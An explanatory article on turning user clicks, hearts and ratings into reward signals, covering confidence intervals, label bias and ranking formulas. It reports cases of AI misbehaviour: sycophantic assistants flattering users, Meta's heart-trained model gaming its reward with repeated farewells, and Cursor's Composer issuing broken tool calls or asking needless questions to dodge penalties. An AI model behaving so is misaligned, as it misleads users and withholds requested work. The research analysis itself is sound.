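# Building reward signals from user engagement and ratings: how much confidence the data earn, and why clicks can diverge from benefit

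## How user feedback becomes a training signal

Companies that run news feeds, video services and chat assistants record how people respond to what they see. They use these records to decide what to show next, which version of a product to release and how to train the models behind it. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts or videos for each user, relies mainly on clicks, watch time and similar behaviour. Developers also train chat assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other reactions to their replies. In both cases, developers turn the responses into a reward signal, a number that they train or select the system to increase. The signal's usefulness depends on how much data it is based on and whether people are better off when it rises.

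### Engagement, ratings and benefit

Suppose a woman tells a chat assistant that a colleague criticised her in a meeting, and asks whether to send the whole department an angry email. The assistant says that she is right and the email is brave, and offers to sharpen the wording. She gives the reply a thumbs-up, spends another twenty minutes polishing the email with the assistant, and sends it. A week later, nobody in the department wants to work with her.

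The twenty minutes are engagement, which is what a user does with an item or reply, such as clicking, watching, continuing or returning. The thumbs-up is an explicit rating, a judgement the user gives deliberately. Benefit is how much better off the exchange left her, by her own considered judgement or by a later outcome, and here it is negative. The company's logs contain the messages and the thumbs-up, but not what happened in the week after.

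Definitions differ on whether ratings count as engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop of platform staff and academics, counts any action on an item as engagement, including both likes and clicks. One reason to separate them is that someone who presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button means to judge the item, while a click or reply may not express a judgment. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) points out that people reply because a post made them angry, click to find out more, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

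The woman and her email are invented, but experiments have produced most of the same pattern with sycophantic assistants, which agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, although the sycophantic replies had worsened their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to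 say that it gave the most useful advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant. An automated classifier flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and these had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average where the transcript showed that the user had taken on a false belief. It was well below average where users had relied on the assistant and acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm mainly when the user has noticed it by the time of rating. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

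### From one event to a decision

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from a user's feedback to a changed product. Users of Meta's chatbot give this feedback by pressing and holding a reply to attach a heart.

The system first logs the heart together with the reply and the conversation before it. The developers then label the record 1 if the reply received a heart and 0 if it did not. About one message in a thousand gets a 1. Of the users who left no heart, some disliked the reply, many were content and moved on, and some presumably never knew that the heart existed, but all of these cases get a 0.

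One label is rarely the whole story, so the next step is to combine several into a score. Feeds usually do this with predictions. A model estimates, for each user and each candidate post, the probability of every action that the platform cares about, and the ranking code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to release a formula of this kind, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Code that the company has since published as X predicts 15 actions per post, from likes, replies and time spent to blocks, mutes and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*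 reports that a larger release in August 2026 included the parameters that weigh the signals.

The weights, which the company chooses, matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05. Post B, with chances of 8%, 0.2% and 0.01%, scores 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.09 and ranks first. Doubling the reply weight raises A to 0.15 and B to only 0.11, so A now ranks first even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

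A feed may need the score only to rank posts, but a chat assistant writes new replies, so its developers need a way to score text that no user has rated. They train a reward model to predict the feedback a reply would get, then use its predictions in place of user feedback to score new replies. Meta's team started from a small language model, replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability, and trained it on a million labelled replies to predict hearts. Other developers train the model on pairs of replies to predict which one a person would prefer. If a reward model has learned that cheerful replies get hearts, it will give a cheerful reply a high score whether or not the content is good.

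Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to change the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The developers have the language model write responses to a prompt, rate them with their reward signals, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Meta's version drew four candidate replies per prompt and trained the model on the one with the best score, for roughly 10,000 rounds. A penalty kept the model near its starting point. The reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions of the assistant to compare: baseline, moderate and aggressive.

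To compare them, the team ran an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. If users had picked their own version, talkative or lonely people might have favored one of them, and a difference in hearts could have come from the users rather than the versions. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance before the test starts, and statistics can estimate how large those chance differences are likely to be.

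Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions in a ranking formula from the metrics used to decide whether to launch a feature, which typically come from experiments lasting one or two weeks. Teams also have goals, which they check over six to twelve months by comparing users who received the new features with users who never did. The company has its own targets, such as daily active users or revenue. Saying that a platform "maximises clicks" leaves unclear which of these is meant.

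### How sure the score is

Most of the scores in this field are proportions, or build on them: the share of replies with a heart, the share of raters who pressed thumbs-up. Say that 70 of 100 raters liked a certain kind of reply. Another 100 raters from the same population would probably give a slightly different count, perhaps 66 or 73. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble, and for a proportion p from n independent ratings it is

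SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula comes from treating each rating as a 1 or a 0 with average p. A rating is 1 with probability p, at a distance of 1 − p from the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, at a distance of p. The variance, or average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), in the same units as p. With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

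A confidence interval turns this into a range. The usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, because about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For the 100 raters it runs from 61% to 79%. The 95% describes the method: over many repeated samples, intervals computed this way would contain the true proportion about 95% of the time. (With a handful of ratings, or a proportion very near 0 or 1, this simple formula does badly and others do better.)

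Since n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times the data.

| Ratings | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 61.0% to 79.0% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 65.5% to 74.5% |
| 1,600 | 1.1 | 67.8% to 72.2% |
| 6,400 | 0.6 | 68.9% to 71.1% |

The first few hundred ratings buy a lot. After that, each further gain in precision costs more than the one before.

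Rare events also take a lot of data to measure, as Meta's test shows. Each version answered at least a million prompts, but at one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The standard error of the difference between two versions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Han and colleagues report a gain of 0.0097 percentage points for the moderate version, with a 95% interval from 0.00073 to 0.0187. Relative to the baseline rate, that is a gain of 9.7%, but it could plausibly be under 1% or nearly 19%. The aggressive version's gain was 28%, with an interval from about 19% to 37%, so there is little doubt that it drew more hearts than the baseline.

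Even these intervals may be too narrow. The team assigned users at random but calculated the standard error as if every prompt were an independent trial. Fifty prompts from one enthusiastic user who gives hearts freely carry less information than fifty prompts from different people. This hardly matters for the aggressive version, but for the moderate one, a standard error 10% larger would make the interval include zero.

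### Precision and validity

Even if the error calculation is perfect and the aggressive version really did raise hearts by 28%, the test cannot show whether its users were better off. In the same experiment, the share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had given no sign of leaving. People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model had learned this pattern, and training on its scores made the chat model say "bye" more often.

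Precision and validity need different evidence. Precision is how close the measured rate of hearts is to the rate that all users would produce, and validity is whether a higher rate means more benefit. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar pair from social science, reliability ("can it be repeated?") and validity ("is it right?"), and notes that most metrics are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters. The standard error measures only precision. It shrinks as n grows, but the gap between hearts and benefit does not depend on n. Ten times as many users would have given Meta a much tighter estimate of the rate of hearts, but no better evidence that a higher rate means more benefit.

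A measure can also be close to benefit but too imprecise to be useful. If 50 users were asked, a month after taking an assistant's advice, whether it had helped, and 30 said yes, the answers would reflect benefit much more closely than a heart does. But the 95% confidence interval would run from 46% to 74%, too wide to distinguish between two decent versions of an assistant. Developers often have to choose between plentiful data on the wrong thing and scarce data on something closer to the right one, and they tend to choose the plentiful data, which give clear answers quickly. OpenAI's small A/B test gave a favourable result for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days because the model flattered its users.

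Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy directly. They gave one model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers on a test of truthfulness. The version told to put accuracy before agreement got 81.9% right, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the version told to agree with the user 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then used these versions, or a fourth version that flattered more mildly, to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the version without special instructions and the one told to agree. A developer choosing by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate of the four. It is less clear whether that would have hurt anyone, because the accuracy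 figures come from the benchmark and not from the participants' own conversations, and the finished emails were of about the same quality whichever version people had used.

Collecting more ratings cannot show whether ratings reflect benefit to the user. That link has to come from a later survey, an outcome, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. Milli and colleagues relied on an assumption in their work on Twitter. They treated a tweet's value to its reader as unobserved, with clicks, replies and retweets as evidence for it. To connect the two, they assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet does not value it. The assumption is reasonable, but no amount of click data could have established it.

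## Choosing a user action and training a model to predict it

Anyone building a reward signal starts from what users already do. The table compares ten common candidates. The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its entries could be higher or lower for a particular product.

| Action | How often | How soon | What else can cause it | Distance from benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
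| Click | Very often | At once | Curiosity, a misleading headline | Far |
| Watch time | Every video | During viewing | Autoplay, a long video, temptation | Far |
| Continuing a chat | Most replies | Minutes | A wrong or incomplete answer | Far |
| Regenerating a reply | Some replies | Seconds | Wanting a second version to compare | Middling |
| Accepting a suggestion | Often, in tools that offer them | Seconds | Accepting it in order to rewrite it | Fairly close |
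| Thumb | Rarely | Seconds to minutes | Tone, agreement, mood | Middling |
| Heart | Very rarely | Often at the end of a chat | Affection, saying goodbye | Middling |
| Stars | When asked | At once | Politeness, a habit of giving top marks | Middling |
| Survey | When asked | Hours to months | Wording, faulty memory | Close, if it asks about the outcome |
| Return visit | Once per user and period | Days to weeks | Habit, need, lack of an alternative | Unclear |

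Most of the frequent user actions are weak evidence of benefit. A user clicks before seeing the content, and a long chat can mean that the assistant keeps getting the answer wrong. Accepting a suggestion is a partial exception. A programmer who accepts a line of code can judge it against her own task, and often learns within minutes whether it works. But she may still delete it later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model, along with 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. The count of kept characters is better evidence because it excludes deleted code.

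Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, compared several signals on Chai, an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. A language model wrote four candidate replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted whether the user would do both. Each ran for thirty days on its own group of new users, and another group had no reward model.

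| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation gave the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be. One plausible reason is that even a bored user will answer a question, whereas people mostly press regenerate because they dislike the response.

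Chai also asked users to give one to four stars to 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Choosing replies by their predicted chance of getting four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Using the predicted chance of at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%, and using at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. The rare bad ratings seem to have held most of the useful information. Factors unrelated to a reply's wording also affect these signals. For example, conversations became 3% shorter when the team added a one-second delay.

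Users often state their objection in their next message, and reducing it to a single number loses the detail. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a YES or NO, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The complaint shows which words were wrong, which a thumbs-down would not. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both be scored 0.8. But keeping the detail doesn't reliably help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of follow-up messages from two collections of real chats to try to improve a model, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

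### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction and was clearly positive or negative. They concede that the choice often begins with "vibes" and is checked later. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of replies, but Meta's chatbot has enough users to make them plentiful. The training set contained 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million replies to collect at that rate.

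For long-term satisfaction the team used retention, meaning that a user was still active between the eighth and fourteenth day after first using the chatbot. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to relate retention to each user's reactions on the first day. The regression held constant, among other things, how many prompts the user had sent and how many images they had requested. It gave the change in the odds of returning for each rise of 10 percentage points in a reaction's ratio (presumably reactions per reply):

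| First-day reaction | Odds of returning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 30% of users return, the odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.46, or a probability of 31.6%. An increase of 10 percentage points is large for something that happens once in a thousand replies. For a user who got ten replies on the first day, it means giving one heart instead of none. So a person who gives a heart is slightly more likely to come back than a similar person who does not.

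This is only weak evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. Warm or lonely people may give more hearts and also return more often, whatever the assistant writes, and the number of prompts they send is a poor measure of warmth or loneliness. An experiment like Chai's avoids this problem by assigning the reward model at random and then counting who comes back. Meta also ran a randomised test, but Han and colleagues report its results for hearts, not retention.

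Returning is also a doubtful sign of satisfaction. Someone who got a complete answer about a visa application may have no reason to open the chatbot again, while someone who has come to depend on it may open it every day. The woman who sent the angry email to her department might well return for help with the apology. Linking retention to satisfaction would require asking the users. Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise true satisfaction, but later call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction". The regression supports only the smaller claim that hearts go with a slightly higher chance of returning.

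### What an unrated reply means

Meta assigned a label of 0 to every reply that didn't receive a heart. That label correctly records the absence of a heart, but it becomes a problem when developers read the resulting score as a measure of how much people liked the reply.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two. A positive reaction requires that the user liked the reply and also that the user bothered to react. If nobody reacts positively to a reply they dislike, then

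P(reaction) = P(liked) × P(reaction, if liked)

Wang and colleagues use copying as their example. People copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy casual chat, however much they enjoy it. With some invented numbers:

| Reply | Liked | Copied, if liked | Copied | Liked, among those not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| Casual chat | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 90% |

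A model trained to predict copying will score the factual answer more than six times as high as the chat reply, although more people liked the chat reply. Nine in ten of the chat replies labelled as failures were successes.

Labelling silence as negative doesn't harm the ranking if satisfied users are equally likely to react to every kind of reply, because the score is then P(liked) times a constant. Hearts don't meet this condition, since a satisfied user is more likely to leave one when saying goodbye. Han and colleagues also found hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

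Wang and colleagues measured this damage on three public datasets with known ratings by simulating users who sometimes didn't react to replies they liked. They trained one reward model with silence as a negative label and another that estimated liking and reacting separately. The first model explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings on the three datasets, and the second explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The gap was widest when few satisfied users reacted, as is usual with hearts.

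This is harder with real logs than in the simulation. The method's guarantee holds only if its estimates of who liked what are already right, and real logs contain only the probability that a user likes a reply multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it copies it. If 30% of users copy a reply, it could be that 60% liked it and 50% of those copied it, or that 50% liked it and 60% of those copied it. To tell these apart, developers need outside information, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they liked the reply.

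Designers can also choose not to interpret silence. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), the instructions for scoring users' reactions label silence and moving on without comment as unclear. This avoids false negatives, but the remaining data come only from people who react, and they may differ from everyone else.

Slow reactions cause a similar error. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that records a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. If a programmer needs twelve seconds to read a long suggestion, the plugin records a rejection before they finish. Some advertising systems instead record every view as a negative example immediately and add a positive example if a click arrives later. With X clicks from Y views, the model learns X/(X + Y) instead of X/Y. This makes almost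 no difference at one click per thousand views. But if users accept 25 suggestions in 100, the model learns a rate of 25/125, or 20%, instead of 25%.

### Undoing the upsampling

In the natural data, only one reply in 1,000 has a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Meta's team therefore upsampled the hearts, raising their share of the million training examples to 10%. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves that when positives (here, replies with a heart) are rare, the amount of information depends on the number of positives. Developers can therefore drop many of the negatives, but cutting them down to the same number as the positives loses information.

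The price is that the model's outputs are far too high as probabilities. To correct them, multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the true base odds to the training base odds:

true odds = predicted odds × [b/(1 − b)] / [b′/(1 − b′)]

Here b is the base rate, the share of all replies that get a heart in real use, and b′ is the share in the training data. Haupt shows in a blog post that the formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a given reply gets a heart are the base odds multiplied by the ratio of how common such replies are among those with hearts to how common they are among those without. Resampling at random within each group changes the base odds but not this ratio, so the formula only needs to replace one set of base odds with the other.

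For Meta's data, the true base odds are 0.001/0.999 = 0.0010 and the training odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The ratio is 0.0090, or about 1/111.

| Model output | Predicted odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

An output of 50% therefore means about a 0.9% chance of a heart. Hearts were a hundred times as common in the training data, but simply dividing the output by 100 would give 0.5%, which is too low by nearly half.

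The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a developer who only wants to pick the best of four replies by heart score can skip it. It matters when the score is compared or combined with another number, such as a cut-off or the other terms of a ranking formula. Suppose users accept 20% of code suggestions, and a developer trains a predictor on equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones. If she hides every suggestion with an uncorrected output below 15%, she will still show some that have only about a 4% chance of being accepted.

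### Yes/no classifiers and pairwise models

Meta's heart model is a classifier: it takes one reply and estimates the probability of a heart. The helpfulness model in the same experiment learned from pairs, in which an annotator had seen two replies to the same prompt and chosen one. The usual method for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

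Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Anything the two replies share, such as the topic or the user's mood, cancels out.

Unlike a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, a classifier doesn't cancel out the effect of the situation. An affectionate role-play gets more hearts than a tax question, so the classifier has to learn about situations as well as replies, and it can do well from the situations alone. Given a random reply with a heart and a random reply without one, Meta's classifier scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some unknown part of that success may come from distinguishing companionship from homework, which doesn't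 help it choose between two answers to the same homework question. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's later character chatbots, reports that reward models could take this shortcut.

Pairwise models are trained on comparisons between replies, but users normally see only one reply per prompt, so ordinary logs contain few pairs. To collect more, developers have to pay annotators or show users two replies at once. The models' scores also have no meaningful zero, so developers can use them to judge which of two suggestions is better, but not whether either is worth showing.

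Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single replies instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply of a pair than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

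That is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty, which is that in real data some prompts attract far more hearts than others. The team picked one reply at random from each pair, so every prompt had an even chance of a 1, and the classifier could gain nothing by learning which prompts attract approval. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to rank replies when the prompt alone doesn't help predict the label, but it probably overstates how well the same method works on hearts.

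### Training on predicted hearts

Before training an assistant on the heart model, Han and colleagues tested the model on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly for hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and its average heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in a live test. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even at 0.8 the model would be useful for spotting a release that users will like less. The team recommends combining the model with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since on its own it mostly rewards a positive tone.

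They then trained the three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
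| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. These gains are somewhat larger than the live gains in hearts themselves, and the moderate version's live gain is statistically uncertain. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale without a true zero. If the scores are on the helpfulness model's original scale, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's, which scored 0.25 lower, about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, so the average loss is modest.

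For users, the replies mainly became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks but about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom reward a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

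The assistant's habit of saying goodbye also shows up in less obvious ways. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and one reply answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Han and colleagues classify the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking (raising the reward in ways that don't serve its purpose), but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. They saw the same farewell turn after turn only in the aggressive version, and a milder form of the habit is easy to miss when reading transcripts.

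The heart model stayed fairly accurate throughout, correctly predicting that users would give more hearts. The problem came mainly from choosing hearts as the action to predict, and a more accurate model would still have favoured farewells. Han and colleagues suggest a different fix, which they leave for later work. The heart score would count only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye is rewarded only where it fits.

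### Rewards that set a threshold

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Unlike a chat assistant, which has to answer, Tab can show nothing. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model must learn when to withhold them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how unequal rewards can teach it to do this.

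In their example, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p is above 25%, so the suggestion should be shown only then. The average reward is 0.15 at p = 40% and −0.15 at p = 10%. In general, with a gain g for acceptance and a penalty c for rejection, a suggestion should be shown when p > c/(g + c). This threshold depends only on the ratio of g to c, so rewards of +3 and −1 would give the same one.

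The developers have to choose the 25% figure themselves, because it reflects a judgement that one welcome suggestion makes up for three unwelcome ones, and counting accepted suggestions can't establish that. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, presumably because a model could otherwise score well by suggesting only closing brackets.

GitHub Copilot instead used a small separate model to decide when to show suggestions, according to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite. The model scored each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Cursor team's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Such a filter needs well-calibrated probabilities, whereas Cursor's method changes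 the suggesting model itself, which never has to output a probability.

Cursor also doesn't use a reward model, because users supply the rewards. The training method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects responses and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. This is feasible because Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day and users accept or reject every suggestion. It would be much harder if users gave only one heart per thousand replies.

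The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This seems to benefit them, although acceptance does not show whether the code was good.

In 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer's rewards draw on what happens after the edit. In a live comparison, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, and Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone may account for some of the improvement.

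The zero reward for doing nothing caused a problem in training Composer. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a correctly formatted instruction called a tool call. The team had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Training then produced a model that issued broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

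Composer could also avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions. It could lose reward for bad code but not for code it had not written, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Tab is meant to hold back when success is unlikely, but a programmer who has asked Composer for a change still needs it. The rate of edits was falling steeply when the team noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

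## Scoring items that have few ratings

A model trained on millions of reactions can score a reply that nobody has rated. But developers also score comments, products or styles of reply from each item's own ratings, and a new item has few. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, gives the standard example. A website has to decide which of two items to list first. One has 2 positive ratings and no negative ones, and the other has 100 positive and 1 negative.

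The plain average ranks an item with two positive ratings and no negative ones above an item with 100 positive and one negative, by 100% to 99%, although two ratings are very little evidence. Net votes, meaning positive ratings minus negative ones, rank this pair correctly, at 2 and 99, but fail on others. In Miller's example, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings has a net score of 200, while one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative has 1,000. The second item ranks higher because more people rated it, even though only 55% of them liked it, compared with 60% for the first.

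### The Wilson lower bound

Miller's solution is to sort items by the lower end of a confidence interval, so that an item needs evidence to rank highly. The simple interval, p ± 1.96 × SE, doesn't work for this. With two positive ratings out of two, the standard error is √(1 × 0/2) = 0, so both ends of the interval are 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests of language models to see how often such intervals contain the true rate. With 100 results per test, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval contained it about as often as stated, even in very small samples. These figures are averages over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they don't guarantee the same accuracy for an item that almost everyone likes.

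Wilson's method takes each possible true rate p and works out the standard error that p would produce. It keeps p if the observed share, p̂, lies within z of those standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The ends of the interval are therefore the values of p for which

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, and its smaller solution is the lower bound:

lower bound = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

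The first two terms, divided by the denominator, give the centre of the interval. At z = 1.96 the centre equals (positive ratings + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), almost as if every item started with two positive and two negative ratings. The square-root term subtracts a margin for uncertainty. The z²/(4n²) term inside the root keeps that margin above zero when all the ratings agree.

For 2 out of 2, the numerator is 1 + 0.960 − 0.960 = 1 and the denominator is 2.921, so the lower bound is 0.34. For 100 out of 101, the numerator is 0.990 + 0.019 − 0.027 = 0.982 and the denominator is 1.038, so the lower bound is 0.95 and the second item now ranks far ahead. The formula also corrects the error of ranking by net votes, because it scores the item that 60% liked at 0.57 and the one that 55% liked at 0.54.

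A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower end is a 97.5% bound. A bound with 5% below it needs z = 1.645, which raises the score for 2 out of 2 to 0.43. The blog EFAVDB reports that Reddit uses 1.281, which would give 0.55. The choice of z therefore greatly affects the scores of new items but hardly affects those of old ones.

### Adding a prior

Another approach starts from a prior, an assumption about the item's score before its own ratings count. For yes/no ratings the usual choice is a Beta distribution, a curve over all true rates from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to

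p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If the true rate is p, the probability of getting k positive ratings out of n is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents. The result, called the posterior, is another Beta distribution with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is

score = (a + k)/(a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding a positive and b negative ratings before any real ones arrive. With a = b = 1, every true rate is equally likely at the start, and the scores are 3/4 = 0.75 for 2 out of 2 and 101/103 = 0.98 for 100 out of 101. With a = 8 and b = 2, which is equivalent to starting with ten ratings that are 80% positive, the scores are 10/12 = 0.83 and 108/111 = 0.97.

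| Score | 2 of 2 | 100 of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes | 2 | 99 |
| Plain average | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wilson lower bound, 95% | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Beta mean, uniform prior | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Beta mean, ten ratings at 80% | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The Beta mean is a weighted average of the item's own share of positive ratings and the prior's share. If an item has two ratings, both positive, and the prior counts as ten ratings with a share of 80%, the item's own ratings get a sixth of the weight, and its score is 1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 80% = 83%. Pulling a score based on few ratings towards the average of comparable items is called shrinkage, and the effect weakens as the item gets more ratings.

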